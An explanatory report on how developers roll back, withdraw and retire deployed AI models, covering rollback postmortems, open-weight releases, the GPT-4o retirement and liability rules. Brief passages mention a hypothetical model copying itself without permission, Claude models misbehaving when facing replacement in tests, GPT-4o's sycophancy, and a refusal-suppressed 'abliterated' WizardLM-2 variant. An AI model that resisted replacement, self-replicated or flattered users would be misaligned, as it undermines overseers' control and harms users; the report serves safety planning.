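O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four phases, which they adapted from US government guidance on computer security. In the preparation phase, the developer works out what could go wrong, which signs should trigger a response and who may order one. It also agrees with customers on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In the monitoring phase, it watches for those signs and investigates alarms. During execution, it first contains the harm, for example by disabling an account, and then fixes the cause. During recovery, it tests the repair, restores the service, informs customers and reviews why nobody caught the problem earlier.

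Some of this preparation is legal. A contract that guarantees customers a minimum amount of running time could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies.

The developer also has to decide which corrections should happen automatically. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, users mark more than 3% of a model's answers as unsatisfactory, and software immediately cuts off all but a few essential customers. Staff find evidence of hacking by 5 a.m., and the head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, as the written plan allows. But if the triggers are too sensitive, staff will start to ignore alarms and customers will lose a working service for no reason. The paper therefore suggests a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown.

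Later guidance focuses more on limiting the size of the response. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) addresses how well an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and how precisely it can control the part that has gone wrong. An organisation that can stop its system but cannot find the cause is likely to shut down more than it needs to. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), contains sample playbooks for particular problems, such as tampering with training data. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* explains that traditional playbooks were not written for agents that act with little or no human supervision.

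*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a stricter standard. People or software must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI system can carry it out. No technical or operational dependency may ever prevent a safe rollback. If one does, the system must stop taking safety-relevant actions until its operators can roll it back again. Under this rule, a hospital that could no longer do a task without its newest model would arguably have to stop using the model for that task.

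Preparations seem less advanced in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's framework that mentions rollback and, "as a last resort", removal from the market. The reviewers wanted the developer to specify in advance what would trigger these steps. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still found that existing incident response models did not fit the risks of the most advanced AI. It called for practice exercises, playbooks tested in operation, and tools for returning to a version known to be safe.

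### The steps of a rollback

In a rollback, the developer detects a problem, confirms its cause, decides to revert, moves users' requests back to the earlier version and checks the result. The most detailed public accounts come from engineers' reports on faults in the software and settings around a model, but replacing the model itself involves the same steps.

A company can take weeks to detect a fault in a deployed model. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says it affected 0.8% of requests at first. Users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests made the problem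 much worse. Two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic had first tried its changes on a small share of traffic, as developers do in a canary release. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples of the problem.

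Engineers try to confirm the cause by reproducing the fault and connecting it to a particular change. Two other faults had appeared in late August, each with different symptoms. One of them could spoil the answer to a prompt and then disappear when someone tried the same prompt again. It also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

A developer may have to revert a change before proving that it caused a fault. Anthropic rolled back that change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users of Opus 3 reported similar problems. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there too, as a precaution. Reverting without proof is sensible when the old version works well and is easy to restore, but harder to justify when the new version contains an important safety improvement.

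A rollback has to cover conversations already in progress as well as new ones. Anthropic's system tends to send all the messages in a conversation to the same server, so a user whose first message went to a faulty server was likely to stay there. Other companies may also run the model, and the change has to reach their platforms too. Anthropic introduced its repair for the misdirected requests on 4 September. By 16 September it had reached all of Anthropic's own services and Google's, but Amazon's platform was still receiving it when Anthropic published its report.

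Sometimes the whole process is fast. In July 2025, OpenAI reversed a faulty code change that had disrupted one of its models for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Requests that fail outright are easy to count. By contrast, returning all of ChatGPT to an earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

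Engineers also have to make sure that a rollback lasts. OpenAI (2026) describes a night in July when a settings change stopped many people from using ChatGPT. Engineers reversed the change by about 2:50 a.m., and the service recovered. They had also tried to block the bad settings, but a bug kept the block from working. At about 4:24 a.m. an automatic system reinstalled the same settings, and the engineers had to repeat the rollback.

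### How many bad responses users receive

A simple formula gives the approximate number of bad responses before a rollback:

bad responses = daily responses × failure rate × days until reverted

If a model gives a billion responses a day, fails once in 100,000 responses and stays in use for three days, users receive 30,000 bad responses. If only 1% of users have the model, and they make as many requests on average as other users, they receive 300 bad responses.

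The second figure assumes that the developer notices the fault equally fast in both cases, which may not be true if the developer relies on complaints. Suppose one bad response in 100 leads to a complaint, and the developer investigates after 30 complaints. Users will receive about 3,000 bad responses before the investigation starts, whatever the size of the release. This takes about seven hours with a full release and 30 days with a 1% release.

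The small release helps mainly after the developer first suspects a fault. If the developer then needs two days to confirm the fault and revert, users will receive another 20,000 bad responses in the full release but only 200 in the small one. To detect the fault sooner in a small release, the developer can have graders check a larger share of the answers instead of waiting for users to complain.

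A partial correction also helps while the developer prepares a rollback. In the three-day example, new instructions that prevented 80% of failures after the first day would reduce the total from 30,000 to 14,000. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, changing the model's instructions before it began the rollback.

The formula counts all the new model's failures, including those the old model would have produced. If the old model fails once in 200,000 responses, it would have given 15,000 bad responses in the same three days, so the release added only 15,000 failures. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, although an agent that deletes a company's database does far more damage than a chatbot that flatters someone.

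### Why going back can be difficult

Rolling back to an old model requires computers to run it on. Anthropic's models are so large that each running copy occupies tens of chips or more. A developer that has reassigned the old model's chips to the new one must switch them back without interrupting the service.

OpenAI (2026) describes an incident caused by too little spare capacity. In February 2026, demand exceeded what one group of servers running GPT-5.2 could handle, as the group had not fully recovered from an earlier reassignment of equipment. Paying ChatGPT users had trouble for about 105 minutes. Engineers moved capacity from elsewhere, but some of it had incompatible settings and caused more errors. The incident did not involve a rollback, but restoring an old model for all of ChatGPT would require the same kind of work on a larger scale. A developer can avoid some of this work by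 keeping the old model running for a few weeks after a release, though this leaves some chips mostly idle. The notice periods before retirement help because the developer has to keep serving the old model to some customers anyway.

Engineers may also be unable to reach the controls. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that in December 2024 new monitoring software overloaded the system that OpenAI uses to manage its servers. Engineers identified the cause within about three minutes of the first alert, but they needed the overloaded system to remove the software. Full recovery took more than four hours. OpenAI promised to build emergency access to that system. According to OpenAI, recovery from another outage six months later was again slowed because engineers lacked emergency tools to quickly reconnect the servers that run its models.

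Instructions and tools that suit the new model may not suit the old one. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, because each model behaves slightly differently. The instruction to write shorter answers was added because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also applied to Opus 4.6, whose score fell by the same 3%. A customer who had gone back to Opus 4.6 that week would still have had the problem. To prevent this, a developer can store each model with the instructions, tools and filters it was tested with, and restore them as a set. Customers who have rewritten their own software for the new model would have to do the same.

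Material the new model produced may also remain after a rollback. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. If a flattering model has recorded that a user is a brilliant inventor, the older model that replaces it may read the note and continue the flattery. OpenAI said that in some cases memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Deleting every note written since the release would solve the problem but also remove information that users wanted ChatGPT to remember. The developer has even less control over documents and code users have saved on their own computers.

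Agents are harder to roll back because they may be halfway through a task. An agent moving 1,000 customer records to a new database might have moved 600 when the developer stops it, leaving neither database complete. If an agent may be under an attacker's control, switching to another model is not enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking the agent's passwords and keys, blocking its outgoing connections and freezing the jobs waiting in its queue. Staff should also save its memory and logs, which they will need to find out what it did.

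An older model that takes over a task may not know why the newer one made its choices. A fault in Claude Code suggests what could go wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to cut computing costs by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software mistakenly kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the fault. For many tasks, it may be safer to stop the agent and have a person decide whether to start again.

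A rollback cannot reverse some of a model's actions, such as sending an email or giving someone a dangerous recipe. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost it $440 million in less than an hour in 2012. A team that needs a day to confirm a fault could not prevent such a loss. Developers of agents can reduce the danger by requiring approval for irreversible actions or delaying them for a few minutes.

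Rolling back a model also restores the old version's faults, as OpenAI found when it restored a version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic. A rollback can also undo security improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer of the known biology jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, so after a rollback from Astra to Sol, the service would depend much more on its filters.

Engineers can also easily remove a repair that other parts of the system still need. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault in how its software chose the next piece of text. In August 2025, it removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause, which exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. Going back to an older version can cause the same problem, so engineers should test the old model again in today's system, even if it ran without problems for months.

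### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer can quickly lose control of a model, as Microsoft did in April 2024. A research group at the company published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it a few hours later. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* repeats a report that the group had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication.

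By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, had already begun running the largest version for its own customers. WizardLM, the group that made the models, had released two of the three sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably allows people to copy, change and redistribute them.

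About a month later, someone published *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a version of the smallest model with weights altered to suppress its refusals, a method called "abliteration". A hosting company was still offering this version in June 2026, more than two years after Microsoft removed the original. The missed test does not mean that WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous, but if it had been, deleting Microsoft's copy would have done little to protect anyone.

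Fine-tuned versions, which customers make by training a model further on their own data, create a similar problem. The largest WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, and would have kept working even if Mistral had withdrawn Mixtral. If customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can switch off the fine-tuned version but can't repair it just by reverting the original model, because the two have separate weights. The customer would have to repeat the training on the earlier model and test the result. If a business partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer depends on the partner's cooperation, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require partners to carry out the developer's corrections.

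A model stored on a phone or in a car can work without an internet connection. The developer can issue an update, but each device has to receive and install it. If a million devices have the faulty model and 95% install the update within a month, 50,000 will still be running the old version.

Stolen copies are even harder to withdraw, since a thief will ignore a request to delete them. Someone can also imitate a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. The imitation may reproduce some of the original's faults, and the original's developer may not know about it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which people use one company's leaked model to write attacks on another company's model. The second company then has to withdraw its model, even though its own weights did not leak.

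They also consider a case they call hypothetical, in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission. In 2023, testers found that GPT-4 and Claude could do many of the necessary steps but not the whole task. Those results are weak evidence about current models, which are far better at breaking into computer systems.

### Publishing weights on purpose

OpenAI delayed the release of a language model in 2025 because it could not withdraw the model afterwards. The company had planned to publish the weights in mid-July, its first such release since GPT-2. On 11 July, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). The OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark added that "this one can't be deprecated," according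 to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

The delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Because it was publishing the weights, the company had to finish whatever tests it considered necessary before the release, whereas in ChatGPT it could have released the model to a few users on schedule and continued testing.

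There are good reasons to publish weights despite this. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity and estimate rare failures with methods that require access to its probabilities. Users can keep private documents on their own computers. A business can keep running the exact version it has tested, even after the developer retires it. Willison quotes Altman as saying before the release that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question, but that not everyone at the company agreed.

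Published weights also protect users against a sudden withdrawal. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers to comply with a US order about access by foreign nationals (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). A business running a published model on its own computers could have kept working. For the same reason, nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. This matters less if better models are already public, because one more gives an attacker little extra help, but the first published model with a dangerous new ability could help an attacker a great deal.

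A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete its own copy and ask the main sharing sites and hosting companies to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. It can also publish a corrected version. Most people with legitimate uses will probably switch if the new version works as well, but people who want the fault have no reason to. Defenders can also study the published copy and train their own monitoring systems to recognise attacks that use it.

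Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could help with the largest users. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI services run on these companies' equipment. They suggest that the companies check the identity of some large customers, such as new ones who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months, and give the police a direct way to report misuse. A cloud company that confirmed the misuse could shut down the service. These measures would not stop someone from running a small model, such as the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM-2, on a single computer at home.

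The most useful precautions come before the developer publishes the weights. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals has less to recover. It can retrain a copy to be as harmful as possible and test that copy, since attackers will be able to do the same. It can also offer the model through its own service for several months first, while it can still correct faults that users find or cancel publication. But this trial will not show what people do with the model once they can change the weights.

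## The cost of withdrawal to users, customers and the developer

Even when a developer can withdraw a model within hours, the people who use it may need weeks or months to adjust. The developer also loses customers, has to do extra engineering work and faces legal risk. These problems tend to grow the longer a model has been in use, and they can make a developer slow to withdraw a model it has reason to distrust.

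### How people and businesses come to depend on a model

Private users' dependence on a model usually starts as habit. They learn which requests it handles well, get used to its tone and tell it about their lives. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually as users kept talking to it. GPT-4o's training may have made attachment more likely. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, OpenAI's researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model.

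Businesses adapt their software to a particular model. Programmers adjust a prompt until the model does what they want, then write checks that rely on the usual format of its answers. Suppose an insurer uses a model to label urgent claims, and staff have adjusted the prompt until about 5% of claims get the label. A new model might interpret the same prompt more cautiously and label 15% as urgent. Staff would then have three times as many urgent claims to read, even if the new model interpreted claims more accurately.

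Researchers can also depend on a model. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify tens of thousands of social media posts. OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January 2027, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the analysis with the same model through OpenAI's standard API.

In regulated work, an approval may cover only the version the reviewers examined. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Such rules protect patients and applicants from an untested replacement, but a hospital that finds a fault in its approved model may have no other approved model to switch to.

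### Replacing a model in one business

Suppose the insurer uses GPT-4o mini. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 14 October 2026, so the insurer has 92 days to replace it.

An insurer that uses a retiring model first has to find every place where it uses it. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using the model and publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their use, broken down by model. These records may not help when a supplier chose the model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that plugins in a company's website software may run on GPT-4o mini. If the plugin's maker holds the account, OpenAI emails the maker, and the insurer may learn of the problem only when the plugin stops working.

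Next the insurer tests GPT-6 Luna, the replacement that OpenAI recommends. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. If the old model mislabels 4% of claims, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 6%, it needs about 1,900 claims for each model, and can use the same claims for both. At 30 seconds per claim, a person will need about 16 hours to decide the correct labels. Measuring rare mistakes, such as labelling a fatal accident as routine, takes far more claims.

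This was harder for customers who ran such tests on OpenAI's own service, because they had to move their tests as well as their prompts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the service was due to become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November, in the middle of the notice period.

The insurer then rewrites its prompts and checks, and tests them again. Anthropic itself needed a few weeks to adjust Claude Code to its own Opus 4.7. An insurer that had fine-tuned GPT-4o mini would have more to do, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the original. OpenAI is also closing its self-service training to existing customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown.

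Finally, the insurer's risk committee has to approve the new version. If the earlier steps take eight weeks, the committee has 36 days left under OpenAI's notice, and would have four under Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days. If an outside regulator also needed 90 days to review the change, the insurer would have to apply within two days of OpenAI's notice, before it had tested anything.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's retirement page gives a typical cost or duration for this work. Customers also have to repeat it. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, 16 months after releasing it in the API. The second replacement should cost less than the first if the insurer keeps its labelled claims and a list of every place where it uses a model.

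### The GPT-4o retirement

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from a user's account as soon as the account received GPT-5, although businesses could still use them through the API.

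Users protested at once. On 8 August Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again, and promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

OpenAI then limited the model without removing it. On 27 September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In late October Altman said GPT-4o would remain available to paying adults, at least for now.

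On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that newer models now had the personality improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The removal date was the day before Valentine's Day, which upset users who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with the model. Organisations on business and education plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, their own versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks (OpenAI, 2026).

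| End of access | What ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT (restored for paying users within days) | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version called chatgpt-4o-latest | 3 months |
| 23 October 2026 | The first API version, from May 2024 | 6 months |
| 14 January 2027 | The remaining API versions, from August and November 2024 | 3 months |

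Only one version of GPT-4o, chatgpt-4o-latest, left the API in February 2026, though *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, gives that month as the end of GPT-4o in the API. That version mattered most to some users. Wu notes that it had offered ChatGPT's March 2025 update through the API, and that OpenAI never published a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o. Users who tried to rebuild their chatbot through the API after 17 February had to use an older version.

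The protests continued for months. A petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, 量子位 reports.

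### How many people the retirement affected

OpenAI published a percentage, 0.1%, but not a number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. To Vima reported that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. The higher estimate seems more likely because ChatGPT already received 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, and 100 million daily users would have had to send an average of 26 messages each.

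The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new conversation. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The daily figure also leaves out anyone who used the model only once or twice a week.

Two studies examined why people objected. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they could not simply recreate it with another model. One wrote of a chatbot persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

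Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights, such as a say in the decision (27.7%, against 14.9% of other posts), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 51.6% demanded rights, but there were only 31 of these posts. If the pattern is real, a developer could reduce anger by keeping the old model available for a while, but this might reduce grief less.

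Wu's study covered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11% personal support or a history of working together. A post could count towards two reasons. Few posts discussed what to use instead.

Lai and Wu both selected posts by the protest's hashtag, so their results describe the protesters and cannot show what share of GPT-4o's users felt the same way. A small group also wrote much of the material. The posts Lai collected came from 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data averaged almost ten posts each.

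### Harm from the withdrawal and harm from the model

Many protesters said the retirement itself was harmful. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expected many users to be fine but some to grieve as if they had lost a friend.

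Others saw the protest as a sign that the model had harmed people. To Vima reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers users' attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that responds closely to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

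The evidence is inconclusive. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so most of the collected cases would probably involve it even if it were no more dangerous than other models. The protesters' accounts have a similar weakness, because people who had been harmed by the model or did not miss it had less reason to post. A developer could measure the effect of a retirement by randomly dividing consenting users into two groups, ending one group's access two months before the other's, and comparing how the groups were doing in between.

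Both accounts can be true. The warmth that comforted one user may have encouraged another's delusions, and someone with a harmful attachment to the model may still suffer when it is suddenly withdrawn. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

OpenAI's timetable for withdrawing GPT-4o is hard to defend whether the model was dangerous or merely little used. A dangerous model should not have stayed available for six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it, and low use was no reason to give subscribers only 15 days to prepare.

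### What developers promise

OpenAI's published minimum notice periods apply to its API. It has given ChatGPT users more notice since the GPT-4o retirement, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model release notes*. But it has not always met its six-month minimum for the API. It gave three months' notice for the last versions of GPT-4o, and its list of retirements includes no safety or legal reason for the shorter period.

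Anthropic has kept to its 60-day minimum notice for retiring a model. It gave customers 189 days' notice of the retirement of Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days' notice of each retirement it has scheduled since December 2025. Anthropic also tells customers the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027, so a business can plan for a replacement long before any formal notice.

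Both companies sell access to fixed versions, which usually have a date in their names. The weights of a fixed version stay the same until the company retires it, so a customer's tests remain useful for longer. A name such as chatgpt-4o-latest refers to whichever version is newest, so the model's behaviour can change without any action by the customer.

Anthropic published its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report of its answers, but it did not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for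 users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a trial support page for those users.

Anthropic has concerns about retiring models because some Claude models misbehaved when facing replacement in fictional tests, and because users and researchers lose something when a model is retired. It also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. It still retires them because the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number.

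Storing a withdrawn model's weights does not by itself let users keep using the model. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full deprecation process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. 量子位 reports that Anthropic kept it available to paying users afterwards.

### The cost of withdrawing voluntarily

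A developer's obligations to its customers after a withdrawal depend mainly on its contracts. A consumer subscription normally buys access to a service rather than to a named model, so a subscriber who loses one model and keeps the others may have little claim to a refund. A business that has paid for dedicated capacity to run a particular model has a stronger claim. A customer's contract may also promise longer notice than the developer's general policy.

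Customers may also leave. If 100,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription over the withdrawal of GPT-4o, OpenAI would have lost about $2 million a month in revenue. Withdrawing a company's main model could cost far more. A developer with publicly traded shares might then have to tell investors about the loss, and the announcement could lower the share price before anyone had confirmed the fault.

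A developer may still have to keep its records after withdrawing a system. In the US, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, which could include the model's weights, its instructions and users' conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order adds storage costs and can conflict with promises to users about deletion.

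Developers may also worry that withdrawing a model will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 partly addresses this concern in US federal courts. As quoted in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the rule covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. Nobody can use such a measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* quotes the official notes on the rule's aim, which is to encourage people to make things safer, or at least not to discourage them.

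The rule protects only measures taken after the injury in question, according to the notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Suppose a chatbot gives Ann dangerous advice about a medicine in March, the developer adds a filter in April, and the filter fails to stop similar advice to Ben in May. Ann cannot use the filter to prove that the chatbot was defective, but the rule does not stop Ben from doing so, because the developer added the filter before his injury. If the developer had withdrawn the model in April, Ben would not have received the advice. The rule therefore protects a complete withdrawal better than a partial correction.

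By the same reasoning, someone harmed by GPT-4o in August 2025 could not use its 2026 retirement to prove a defect, but the rule would not exclude evidence of the April 2025 rollback. It is less clear how a court would treat delusions that developed over several months spanning the rollback.

The rule also lets an injured person use a later fix to show that a safer version was feasible, if the developer argues that it was not. Courts differ on what counts as a measure and on whether the rule covers contract disputes, so a business customer might be able to use evidence that an injured user could not. State rules vary too. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect can help prove that the defect existed. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer vague notices, which are less useful to customers who need to know what went wrong.

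### Liability for leaving a fault in place

Keeping a faulty model in service also increases the developer's legal risk. Once a developer knows about a danger, claims over later injuries are harder to defend against, and plaintiffs can use its test results and internal messages to show what it knew. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the people suing OpenAI, argues that the company knew of GPT-4o's dangers and should have acted sooner.

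The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases this risk. It covers people harmed by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not that the developer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for chatbots. A business cannot use the Directive to recover its own losses, such as the insurer's costs of replacing a model, and would have to rely on its contract.

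The Directive is stricter with makers who keep control of a product. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, that was under its control. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that being able to supply updates counts as control. OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time, so the company would find it hard to argue that a known fault was no longer its responsibility.

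Models already on the market stay under the older rules at first. But DataGuidance explains that substantially modifying a product through a software update counts as placing it on the market again. A developer that often makes large changes to its service may therefore soon come under the new rules.

The Directive gives less protection than Rule 407 to a developer that acts voluntarily. An EU court deciding whether a product was defective considers any recall or other safety measure, including one by the maker, but the measure does not by itself create a presumption of defect. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer can replace a model with a safer one without conceding that the old one was defective.

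These rules give developers a reason to withdraw a model in clear cases. If a developer has confirmed that a model is causing serious injuries and cannot correct it quickly, every day of delay adds claims that the developer will struggle to defend against. In the US, a prompt and complete withdrawal also gives earlier victims little new evidence against the developer.

When a developer is unsure whether a fault is real, it has less incentive to withdraw the model and may prefer a smaller correction. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost $20 million, and that leaving it unchanged would lead to $100 million in claims if a suspected fault is real. A new filter would cost $2 million and prevent 70% of those claims. A developer that considers only its own costs will do nothing if it thinks the chance of a real fault is below about 3%, add the filter if the chance is between 3% and 60%, and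 withdraw the model if it is higher. It may also avoid investigating, because a written record of its suspicions could later be evidence that it knew of the danger.

The calculation also leaves out much of the harm to users. Many injured people never sue, so a developer that decides based on its legal costs may keep a dangerous model available too long. People who lose a model that helped them usually have no legal claim, so the developer may also withdraw a model with less notice than they need.

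## Legal powers to order a withdrawal

When a developer keeps offering a model it has reason to distrust, a government may be able to intervene. EU law expressly provides for withdrawing AI models. US officials mostly have to use powers meant for other purposes, such as consumer protection and road safety.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a withdrawal from a recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have received it. If 40 hospitals are running a faulty scheduling system and ten more have ordered it, a withdrawal stops the ten deliveries, and a recall applies to the 40 systems already in use.

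Both definitions cover only AI systems. The Act also provides for withdrawing and recalling general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but does not define either term for them. The distinction between withdrawal and recall is hard to apply to a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer supplies it anew with every answer. Withdrawing such a model could mean refusing new customers or cutting off all customers, so the Commission would have to specify which it wanted.

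### Powers over AI systems

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the rules on AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the AI Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

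If the company does too little, the authority can ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits altogether, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

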